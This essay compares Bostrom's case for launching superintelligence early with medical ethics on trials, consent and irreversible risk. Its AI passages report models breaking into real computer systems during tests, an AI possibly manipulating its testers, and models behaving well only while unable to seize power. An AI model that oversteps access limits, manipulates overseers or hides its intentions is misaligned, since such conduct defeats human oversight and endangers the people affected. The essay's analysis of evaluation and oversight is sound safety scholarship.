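Progress in mathematics has been much greater. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than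 from 1992 to 2025. These results make Bostrom's expectation of much faster science harder to dismiss.

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, but medical researchers have to wait to see what a drug does in people. Researchers also know far less about ageing than mathematicians know about the rules of a proof. Even if AI designed a thousand promising treatments in a day, doctors might still not know which, if any, were safe to take for 50 years.

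Curing diseases one at a time would not make lives very long either. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated in 1990 that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most people saved from cancer would soon die of something else. A superintelligence that cured the major diseases but could not stop ageing would offer something like the 20 extra years in Bostrom's smaller example, where the break-even risk is 33% before discounting.

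Part of Bostrom's claim would be fairly easy to test if a treatment existed. Among 10,000 people aged 80, roughly 500 die each year. If the treatment gave them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about seven would die each year, and researchers would see the difference within months. They could not learn so quickly whether the effect lasted for centuries, or whether the treatment caused a new disease after 30 years.

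Even a cure that worked would take time to reach people, and they would have to agree to take it. Combination drugs made HIV treatable in 1996, but in 2010 only about a quarter of people with the virus were receiving them. Covid-19 vaccines spread much faster, and about half the world's population had received at least one dose within a year of the first approvals.

The delay can lower Bostrom's break-even risk considerably. Suppose a launch succeeds, but people keep dying at the old rate for ten years before the cure arrives. Without discounting, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 96%. At a 3% discount rate, with no other adjustment, it falls from 44% to 31%, and a 20-year delay lowers it to 21%.

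### How doctors proceed when the risk is unknown

Doctors can try a new treatment without knowing its death rate. When researchers first test a drug in people, they limit the damage a wrong guess could do. They usually set the first dose at no more than a tenth of the human equivalent of a dose that caused no harm in animals. They raise it only if the first few volunteers have no serious reaction, as in phase 1 cancer trials. Before the trial starts, they write into the plan which reactions will stop it.

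In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men in quick succession. Within a day, all six were critically ill as their immune systems attacked their organs, though all survived. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the receptor the drug acts on, so the animal tests could not have revealed the danger. European regulators now expect researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others.

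In a trial in Rennes ten years later, doctors gave a drug called BIA 10-2474 to 84 healthy volunteers without any severe reactions. They then gave six more people a higher daily dose. On the fifth day, one of the six fell ill with what proved to be severe brain damage, and later died. Others in the group suffered lasting harm. The earlier volunteers' good results were accurate but could not reveal a danger that appeared only above a certain dose.

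AI developers can copy much of this method. They can give a new model to a few testers before releasing it, widen access in stages and decide beforehand which results would make them stop. After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, then resumed most of its testing about two months after the pause (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

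Developers have some advantages over doctors, because they can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail and record everything it writes. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million such records for incidents similar to four in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. No clinical trial produces that many observations. The company had missed the fourth incident in an earlier, smaller search and found it only while gathering records to share with METR.

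Other parts of the method may fail with AI. Low doses protect volunteers because a drug's effects usually grow fairly predictably with the dose, but Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A weaker model may also be a misleading stand-in for a stronger one, as the monkeys were for the men in London. An AI that could not seize power has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about one that could.

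Small trials also work because the drug affects only the volunteers. The Mythos 5 tests, however, affected people who had not agreed to take part. Häggström also points out that a sufficiently persuasive AI could manipulate its testers. If a system became dangerous only once it could overpower humanity, the first test at that level would expose everyone, and there would be no chance to learn from a failure.

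A defender of Bostrom could reply that the danger is unlikely to appear all at once. The incidents of 2026 may be like side effects at a low dose, and developers who study them may be able to fix the cause before the stakes rise. This hope is reasonable if AI abilities increase gradually and developers stop when they see warning signs.

### Who judges the risk

Many surgeons earn more if the patient agrees to an operation, and a surgeon who has invented a technique may want to see it succeed. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about research or financial interests that could affect their judgement. Since 2013, American drug and device companies have also had to record their payments to doctors for a public register.

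Disclosing financial interests is not always enough to protect patients. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old whose inherited liver disorder was mostly under control, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. James Wilson, who ran the institute behind the trial, had founded a company that stood to profit from the research, and the university had a stake in the company. The consent form mentioned these interests, but the FDA later found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. Medicine therefore also relies on oversight by people with less to gain. Members of an American ethics board may not vote on a study in which they have a conflicting interest, and a separate committee often monitors the results of a large trial and can recommend stopping it.

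AI companies largely assess their own products, and outside reviewers work on terms the companies accept. METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR's evaluators had much greater access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. An unpaid agreement let Anthropic review and edit METR's September summary of its tests on a later model, Mythos 5.1, before METR signed off on it.

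In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can take away any power the evaluator METR has. Gyges adds that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm.

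METR has still been willing to criticise the company. In May it judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the text. In October Anthropic let METR publish the phrase "far from adequate" without removing anything. So the reviews provide information that the company might have preferred to leave out. But unlike the FDA, which can withhold approval, METR cannot delay a release. The AISI does not claim that power either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several risk-management practices, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

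Unlike a surgeon whose patient dies, a developer would also die if a launch killed everyone, and so has a strong reason to be careful. Häggström suggests this may not be enough, because company leaders may think that someone else will build the system if they do not, or that it will be safer in their hands than in a rival's. They may also be overconfident about solving the technical problems, and they have investors and markets to satisfy. So people who take the danger seriously can still go on building. ABC News reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for a slower pace (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*).

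Developers sometimes delay, drop or restrict their models. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Amodei has published a list of costly steps that Anthropic has taken, including delaying one of its Mythos models and adding strict filters against help with biological weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that these steps came at a substantial cost.

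The companies that set these standards can also loosen them. Mowshowitz also relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's current safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Researchers running a drug trial would need an ethics board's approval before changing the rules that protect their volunteers.

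## Consent when the treatment is given to everyone

An ethics board can approve a drug trial, but each volunteer must still agree to take part. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011) requires American researchers to get that agreement from the volunteer or a legal representative, allow enough time to think it over, and minimize any pressure. They must also explain the risks, possible benefits and alternatives, and tell volunteers that they can leave at any time.

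Ordinary treatment also depends on consent. A competent adult may accept an operation with a high death rate, or refuse one that would save their life. A doctor who goes ahead without permission commits battery unless the case is an emergency, as Stonecipher explains in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* (2007). This is true even if the treatment works. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota woman agreed to surgery on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one. The state's supreme court held that he had needed her permission, however skilfully he operated.

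An operation can be good medicine for a patient who chose to risk their life and an assault on one who did not, even if the odds are the same. People vary widely in what they would risk for more years of life. One commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post objected to the surgery analogy because risky surgery endangers the person who decides to have it, while a failed AI launch would also kill everyone who had no say.

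### The driver who asks

Häggström opens his 2025 paper with a taxi ride. A passenger is in the back seat with two close relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift. The impatient driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger says no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The driver at least asks first, whereas Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

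The refusal is easy because five minutes is worth so little, whereas the benefit Bostrom describes is centuries of life. If the passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk could be well worth taking for the passenger. But the two relatives in the car are healthy, and they would die in the crash too. They may well agree out of love, but the patient can't agree for them. A bigger benefit makes people more likely to agree, but the driver still needs their consent.

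### A veto for everyone or for no one

Häggström concedes that medicine's idea of consent is hard to apply to large projects. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 that a procedure is not informed consent if individuals cannot opt out. If everyone affected has a veto, a single refusal stops the project. In a world of 8.2 billion people, there would be 8,200 refusals even if only one person in a million refused. Nobody could have built a railway or a power station under that rule. But without a veto, some people will bear a risk they never accepted.

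Hansson also objected that informed consent asks people to accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they should help shape it. A public vote on launching a superintelligence that a company had already built would have this defect, because the voters would have had no say in whether to build it or try something narrower first.

Häggström thinks the closest comparison is geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight back into space. Wong (2015), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, considers three models of consent for such projects. People give explicit consent by saying yes, and implied consent by their actions, such as rolling up a sleeve for an injection. Hypothetical consent means they would say yes if asked. Implied consent is of little use for superintelligence, because people who use a chatbot are not signalling that they accept a risk of extinction,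 and people who avoid chatbots would run the same risk.

In *Earned Consent*, a paper on geoengineering, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that the consent of states and their citizens is not absolute and that others can override a refusal. Supporters of launching AI early could argue something similar, since a worldwide ban would also affect everyone, and people who are dying have not agreed to wait.

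Patients can refuse almost any treatment but cannot insist on an unproven one, as the court ruled in the Abigail Alliance case. If this rule applied to superintelligence, one person's refusal would count for more than another's wish to go ahead. But a patient who refuses surgery usually bears the consequences alone, whereas people who block a launch might also cause others to die. The medical rule therefore gives only limited support to a veto.

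Häggström proposes collective consent. In 2025 he called for democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström wrote that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive. He asked instead for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

Democracies sometimes impose medical risks on people who object. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine for a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. Later American data showed about one death per million first-time vaccinations. Jacobson could pay the fine and stay unvaccinated, and the justices suggested that a person whose health made the vaccine dangerous might deserve an exemption. People on the losing side of a vote on superintelligence could not opt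 out, and even a P(doom) of 1% is ten thousand times the risk from the vaccine. A majority vote would give a launch far more authority than a company board's decision would, but it would still expose a minority to a large risk against their will.

### Deciding for people who cannot consent

About three in ten people are under 18, and many adults have dementia or another condition that prevents them from making medical decisions. Parents normally decide for their children, and doctors expect them to act in the child's interests. A surrogate for an adult should try to choose what the patient would have chosen.

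Surrogates have less freedom than patients. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court wrote that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. The case concerned a girl selling religious magazines in the street, and courts have since cited it when ordering blood transfusions for children whose parents objected on religious grounds. In research, American parents may enrol a child in a trial with serious risks if the child could benefit and the balance of risk and benefit is at least as good as with the alternatives. A parent could accept a dangerous treatment for a dying child on these terms, but the same treatment would be much harder to justify for a healthy ten-year-old with some 70 years to live.

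Surrogates also often misjudge what patients want. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies and found that surrogates, mostly close relatives, predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. In the study that Bostrom cites, surrogates misjudged the wishes of hospital patients over 80. Anyone who proposes to choose for billions of strangers should worry about making similar errors.

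The law lets doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without asking anyone, partly because it assumes the patient would want to be saved. Stonecipher cites a 2006 Illinois appeals court ruling that doctors may not rely on this assumption if they have reason to believe the patient would refuse.

### The exception for emergency research

A 1996 rule allows American researchers to test an unproven treatment on people who have not agreed to it. It was introduced after strict consent requirements caused the kind of deadlock that Häggström describes. Researchers could not ask patients in cardiac arrest for permission, and a moratorium "essentially shut down resuscitation research for almost 4 years", according to *Research Without Consent* (2003).

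In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the FDA called its rule allowing some emergency research without informed consent a "narrow exception". An ethics board must approve each study, and a doctor who is not taking part in it must agree. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lists the other main conditions. The conditions apply to drugs and medical devices, so no AI company has to meet them, but they show when regulators consider it acceptable to experiment on people without asking.

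| Condition for emergency research | Would a launch of superintelligence meet it? |
|---|---|
| Participants' lives are in danger and they need treatment | Only for the gravely ill |
| Existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Yes for ageing, no for many diseases |
| Researchers need a study to learn whether the treatment is safe and works | Partly; they need evidence, but a launch would expose everyone and leave no comparison group |
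| Participants' medical condition prevents them from consenting | No for most adults |
| Treatment must begin before a representative could consent | No |
| Researchers cannot identify likely participants in advance | No, since everyone alive would take part |
| Animal tests and other early studies suggest a direct benefit | No comparable studies exist |
| The risks are reasonable given what researchers know | Disputed |
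| The study would be impracticable without the exception | Yes if everyone must agree, no if a majority is enough |
| Researchers work out how soon treatment must start, and use that time to seek consent from a representative or ask whether a relative objects | No developer has done this, and for most people the time available is decades |
| Researchers have a consent form ready for anyone able to use it | No |
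| Researchers consult the communities involved and publish the plan, risks and expected benefits | Partly, through companies' risk reports |
| Researchers publish the results afterwards | Only if the launch succeeds |
| An independent committee monitors the data | Partly, through outside reviewers whom companies can overrule |
| Participants or their families learn of the study as soon as possible and can withdraw | No |

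Bostrom's case is strongest on the condition about practicability. No developer could get consent from eight billion people one by one, just as no paramedic can get it from a patient whose heart has stopped. But most adults can read, argue and vote, and have decades to do so, while the paramedic's patient is unconscious and has minutes to live. The difficulty is the number of people, which is a reason to ask them collectively rather than not at all.

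According to UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings*, a waiver parallel to this exception, for research outside the FDA's authority, does not cover studies involving prisoners or pregnant women. An AI launch would expose both groups to the risk.

### The PolyHeme trial

In the mid-2000s, the American company Northfield Laboratories used the exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from expired human blood. Paramedics gave either PolyHeme or salt water to badly injured patients in shock from blood loss. Ambulances did not carry donor blood, and salt water cannot carry oxygen, so this part of the trial caused little controversy.

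The dispute was over treatment at the hospital. Donor blood was available there, but patients in the PolyHeme group went on receiving up to six units of the substitute instead, for as long as 12 hours after their injury. Staff tried to get consent from the patient or a representative, but the patient stayed in the experiment unless someone withdrew them.

Three bioethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, wrote an open letter to the ethics boards involved. Grassley (2006), then chairman of the US Senate's finance committee, sent it to the FDA and asked officials to answer its arguments. The three supported research without consent in the ambulance but argued that the exception to consent ended once blood was available. Northfield replied that blood was not always satisfactory, since organ failure was more common in patients who received transfusions. The critics pointed out that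 those patients were also more badly injured.

The FDA's guidance favoured the company because it classed an existing treatment as "unproven or unsatisfactory" if doctors did not know whether the new one was better. Stonecipher objected that almost any treatment can be improved, so this interpretation made the condition almost meaningless. Supporters of a launch would have to stretch the condition further, by treating 40 more years of ordinary life as an emergency for which existing remedies are unsatisfactory.

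The critics also wondered why the trial withheld blood for 12 hours. The median journey to hospital took only 26 minutes, according to *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*. Kipnis and his colleagues thought the design might be meant to imitate battlefield conditions, where wounded soldiers can wait many hours for evacuation. If so, injured civilians were taking an extra risk to benefit other people.

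Northfield's safeguards did little to inform the public. Duke Health's *Results of Blood Substitute Trial Show No Survival Advantage to Trauma Patients* describes how each hospital held information sessions and residents could opt out. Relias Media's *No-consent study raises concern over patient rights* reports that in practice they could opt out only by wearing a special bracelet before getting hurt. Researchers in Albany, New York, telephoned more than 10,000 local people and found that almost none had heard of the trial (Bioethics Today's *The Wonders of Polyheme...By Press Release*). An AI developer could likewise publish a long risk report that most of the people it concerned would never see.

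Of the 714 patients, 13% of those given PolyHeme died, compared with 10% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in 2009, and Northfield filed for bankruptcy (*Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023)). Other research under the exception has saved lives. In the PAMPer trial, air ambulance crews gave injured patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, and the death rate among these patients was 9.8 percentage points lower than among those given standard care (*Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*). Requiring consent from every patient would have prevented both trials.

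### Whether everyone would say yes

Bostrom does not discuss consent, but one could argue from his calculation that each person has a reason to agree to a launch that would raise everyone's life expectancy. A developer who cannot ask them all might then act on the answer they would give.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised this kind of reasoning in the 1970s, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, then learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody could make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

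Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers a more careful version of the argument. Contractualists think an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare individuals' complaints one at a time and do not add up small benefits to many people to outweigh a grave harm to one. Risk is a difficult subject for them because almost any public project will eventually kill someone, and that person seems to have a very strong complaint.

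In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick discusses a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will leave each with a paralysed leg. A second vaccine gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. If the second vaccine is used, about 1,000 children will die.

Frick argues for judging the choice by each child's prospects beforehand, a position called *ex ante* contractualism. A parent thinking only of their own child could sensibly prefer the second vaccine, so choosing it can be justified to every child, including those who later die. This is probably the best philosophical support for Bostrom's position, because if a launch improves each person's prospects, nobody has a complaint about the risk on Frick's view.

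Critics prefer to judge by how people end up. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that a decision-maker who lacks some information should, where possible, make the choice they would make if they had it. An official choosing between the vaccines knows that the second will kill about 1,000 children. If the official also knew which children would die, the choice would be between letting them die and leaving a million with a paralysed leg. A contractualist would then choose the first vaccine, and on this argument should choose it even without knowing who would die.

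Frick himself rejects some gambles that would be in everyone's interest beforehand. For example, a government might lower everyone's risk of disease by holding a lottery and forcing the losers into lethal experiments. Frick objects that doctors would eventually have to seize a particular person, who could reasonably refuse whatever the odds had been before the draw.

These objections are weaker against a launch of superintelligence than against the vaccine or the lottery. If a failed launch kills everyone, nobody dies so that others can live longer. The all-or-nothing risk is alarming, but it makes the launch fairer, at least among people now alive. A decision-maker with full information would launch if the launch was going to succeed and refuse if it was not, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know the outcome.

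The argument's claim that everyone's prospects improve is harder to defend. The children in Frick's example all face the same virus and the same odds, and they are too young to be asked for consent. Adults differ in how long they expect to live, how much risk they will tolerate and whether they want a very long life. In Bostrom's basic model, average life expectancy rises, but for a contractualist the gamble must be justifiable to each person.

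### People with more or less to gain

The table shows how a launch with a 40% P(doom) would affect three people. It uses Bostrom's assumed lifespan after a successful launch and his 3% discount rate, but not his adjustments for quality of life or risk aversion.

| Years the person expects to live without a launch | Discounted years without a launch | Discounted years with a launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
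| 9 | 7.1 | 19.5 | 12.4 more |
| 40 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 1.4 more |
| 60 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 1.9 fewer |

The average person gains slightly, the oldest gains a great deal and the youngest loses. If life after a launch were twice as good, all three would gain at this level of risk. Even then, the youngest would lose if P(doom) rose above 67%, while the oldest would still be willing to go ahead at 89%.

Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier AI launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a safer one. Many philosophers and economists give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a view called prioritarianism, and he argues that this is a reason to launch sooner still. He finds that poor countries are not an exception, because people there have fewer years left on average even though their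 populations are younger. He also expects concern for family to make little difference overall, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents'.

The economist James D. Miller had a stroke at 57, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain, and lives with constant pain. He believes that AI far smarter than people would probably lead to human extinction. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he describes himself as opposing AI progress while needing it for his own recovery.

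Miller has also had to make a real decision about treatment. Surgery would be extremely risky. Radiation might lower his chance of another stroke over several years, or might do nothing, and his doctors disagree about it. He is inclined to have neither and accept a risk of a few percent a year. He reasons that a risky treatment will have been pointless if AI kills everyone, and that a much safer one may soon be available if AI transforms medicine. This is only one person's view, and it depends on expecting AI to advance quickly. But he is sick and could gain a lot from superintelligence, and he still doesn't want developers to rush towards it.

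Bostrom's argument about the poor assumes that they would receive the treatment. He mentions that a country leading AI development might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he leaves these questions outside the scope of his paper. One LessWrong commenter listed ways in which rich people or countries might keep life extension to themselves, and imagined a case in which only 3,000 billionaires received it and average life expectancy rose by a little over four hours.

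The risk a person should accept depends heavily on their chance of receiving the treatment. Suppose someone with 40 years left has a one-in-ten chance of receiving it after a successful launch, and otherwise lives as before. Their break-even risk is 77% if they count all years equally. At a 3% discount rate, it is only 7%, compared with 44% for someone sure of being treated. A person with no chance of treatment should accept no risk, unless a launch would improve their life in some other way.

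HIV drugs spread slowly even after their price had fallen steeply, so medicine might be slow to reach poor people even if superintelligence made it so cheap that nobody had a reason to withhold it. If poor people's interests are a reason to launch superintelligence early, they are also a reason to decide who will get the treatment before anyone takes the risk.

### The planner and the patient

Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis puts a utilitarian planner in the patient's place. He said counting healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and, for some, a world they can understand.

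Bostrom answered most of these points separately. He had discussed concern for children, and noted that concern for parents supports the opposite conclusion. He suggested that superintelligence might help people understand the world, since most cannot explain the devices they already use. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis he had postponed.

He answered the charge about the planner by saying that working out the consequences of a choice does not settle who should make it. He added that the outcome would probably depend on processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the useful question was how people with some influence should try to nudge those processes.

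The first part of this reply is sound, and it shows that Bostrom does not recommend that a planner overrule everyone. The second part moves his argument further from the surgery analogy. If doctors expected someone else to decide on a patient's surgery, through a process of doubtful legitimacy, the patient would want to fix that process before discussing the odds. Also, a company leader or a government official can act on Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", while nearly everyone else can only hope to be consulted.

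### What people say when asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. They did not say how to measure public buy-in.

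The institute also polled 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. A YouGov poll of British adults in January 2025, commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, found that 60% favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans. Campaigners can choose questions that suit them, but Gallup, which was not campaigning for a ban, found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety even if they slowed development, while 9% preferred speed.

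None of these polls included Bostrom's trade-off. People who say that developers should wait for proof of safety may not have considered that they themselves could die while waiting. Häggström guesses that if people were asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. He may be right, but patients do answer hypothetical questions of this kind, and their answers depend on how ill they are and how the interviewer describes the risk.

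In a footnote, Bostrom gives reasons not to take stated preferences at face value. People may be mistaken about the facts or their own interests, and they may say what they think others want to hear. Doctors have the same difficulty with patients. They explain the risks and benefits again, and if a competent adult still refuses, they do not operate, even when they are sure the patient is wrong.

American and British polls are also a poor guide to the majority that Häggström wants. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought that AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about everyday AI, but the gap suggests that a worldwide vote on superintelligence might turn out quite differently from an American one. Until there is such a vote, the available polls give developers reason to expect that many people would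 refuse. An emergency room doctor with reason to expect a patient to refuse could not presume consent.

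## A failure that kills everyone and cannot be undone

Even if everyone consented to a launch, the risk they accepted would differ in kind from the risk surgical patients accept. Suppose 10,000 patients each have an operation with a 5% death rate. About 500 of them will die, and the total is almost certain to fall between 430 and 570. If 10,000 people instead share a single 5% risk, the expected number of deaths is still 500, but there is a 95% chance that nobody dies and a 5% chance that everybody does.

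Launching superintelligence would be a *correlated risk*, meaning one that strikes either everyone exposed to it or no one, as in the second case. For people who care only about their own survival, the two cases are identical, since each person's risk is 5% in both. Bostrom's break-even formula also gives the same answer for both. The difference matters only to someone who cares about the whole group or what happens afterwards.

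### Learning from deaths

Surgeons who treat one patient after another can find out that they were wrong about the risk. If the true death rate were 20% instead of 5%, they would see about ten deaths on average among the first 50 patients, rather than two or three, and could stop before operating on the other 9,950. When everyone shares a single risk, nobody is left to correct the estimate if the launch fails. If it succeeds, the survivors learn little about the risk, because a launch with a 20% chance of failure would also succeed most of the time.

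*The AI Risk Spectrum* separates catastrophic from existential risks by whether humanity can recover. A catastrophe may affect a tenth of the world's population, but the survivors can recover. With an existential risk, "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition". Existential risks also include outcomes in which people survive but can never regain control from an AI or a dictatorship.

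Many of medicine's safety rules came after a disaster. After thalidomide, Congress demanded proof that drugs work, and after the TGN1412 trial, European regulators changed how researchers give a drug to its first volunteers. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), cite the saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood" and argue that governments must write the rules for AI before a catastrophe.

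Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the comparison with medicine, writing that deciding about advanced AI is "not like weighing the risks of a new drug", because the danger is global and extinction is permanent. They think the benefits could justify the risk only if it were negligible, such as less than 0.001% per century.

That is an extremely strict standard, a tenth of Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers. A superintelligence that protected people from those dangers could pose ten times the permitted risk and still leave humanity no worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues do not derive the figure or weigh it against the people who would die while developers tried to meet it. But their objection to the drug comparison does not depend on the exact number.

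Medicine has dealt with a milder version of this problem in pig organ transplants. In 1997 virologists reported that viruses carried in pigs' DNA could infect human cells in the laboratory. Pig organs might save patients who would otherwise die waiting for a human donor, but a new infection could in theory spread from those patients to the public. The FDA halted trials of pig tissue that October until researchers could test for the viruses. Later American guidelines called for lifelong monitoring of recipients. In 1999 researchers reported that tests of 160 people treated with living pig tissue had found no infections.

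The patients' desperation was not enough reason to allow the treatment once other people might be at risk. Regulators let a few closely watched patients go first without requiring proof that the risk was zero. This was possible because an infection would probably have become noticeable in one person before it reached millions.

### Whether it is worse for everyone to die together

Many people feel that one disaster killing 500 people is worse than 500 separate deaths. Researchers call this *catastrophe aversion*. When two policies have the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse person prefers the one whose death toll varies less, and so would choose the 10,000 separate operations over the single shared risk.

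People may not generally think this way. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed studies from psychology and economics and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. A well-known 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman showed that people can favour the riskier option. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Given a choice between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, 78% took the gamble. When the researchers described the same options as lives saved, 72% preferred the certain result.

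There is also a principled reason to prefer the gamble. Decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that wanting to spread risk fairly conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes. The conflict arises even with only two people. In each row below, the expected number of deaths is one.

| How the deaths are decided | Number of deaths | Equal chances? | Same fate? |
|---|---|---|---|
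| One named person dies | Always one | No | Never |
| A coin toss picks who dies | Always one | Yes | Never |
| Each person tosses a separate coin | None (25%), one (50%) or two (25%) | Yes | Half the time |
| One coin toss decides for both | None (50%) or two (50%) | Yes | Always |

Someone who cares about fairness will probably prefer tossing a separate coin for each person to condemning a named person. But separate coins bring a 25% chance that both people die. If someone with this preference judges policies purely by the number of deaths, they must also prefer a 50% chance of two deaths and a 50% chance of none to one certain death. Keeney called this attitude "risk prone", and it is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

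Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott tested Keeney's idea in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982). They compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population with a small, separate risk to each member. In a large population, separate risks that cause one death on average would give a 37% chance of no deaths, 37% of one and 26% of more. Most people showed catastrophe aversion rather than Keeney's preference for spreading the risk. Together with the later review, this suggests that people have no settled attitude that a planner could apply to AI. The imagined disasters also left most of society intact.

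In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Robert Winkler considered fairness both in the risk each person faces beforehand and in who actually dies. A launch that kills everyone or no one is fair in both ways, at least if everyone would share the benefits of success.

A shared risk may also be better for families. If four relatives each face a separate 5% risk of death, there is a 19% chance that at least one dies, usually leaving the others to grieve. If they share one 5% risk, there is a 95% chance that they all survive, and no chance that a parent outlives a child. Someone whose greatest fear is losing their family could reasonably prefer the shared risk.

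But the fairness of a shared death does little for the people who die. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if equality were good in itself, a disaster that blinded everyone who could see would be an improvement in one respect, since the blind would no longer be worse off than others. This levelling-down objection, as he called it, applies especially strongly to extinction, where saving a few people would make the outcome less equal but plainly better.

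### The argument over footnote 21

In footnote 21, Bostrom lets P(doom) mean the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. This reading underlies the deal that a LessWrong commenter described, in which 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. About 250 million people would survive, roughly the world's population two thousand years ago.

The commenter argued that, in Bostrom's simplest model, this deal is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares even slightly about future people should think the launch is worse, because the survivors of the deal could have descendants and rebuild. The commenter concluded that since nearly everyone would find the deal monstrous, they should find the launch monstrous too.

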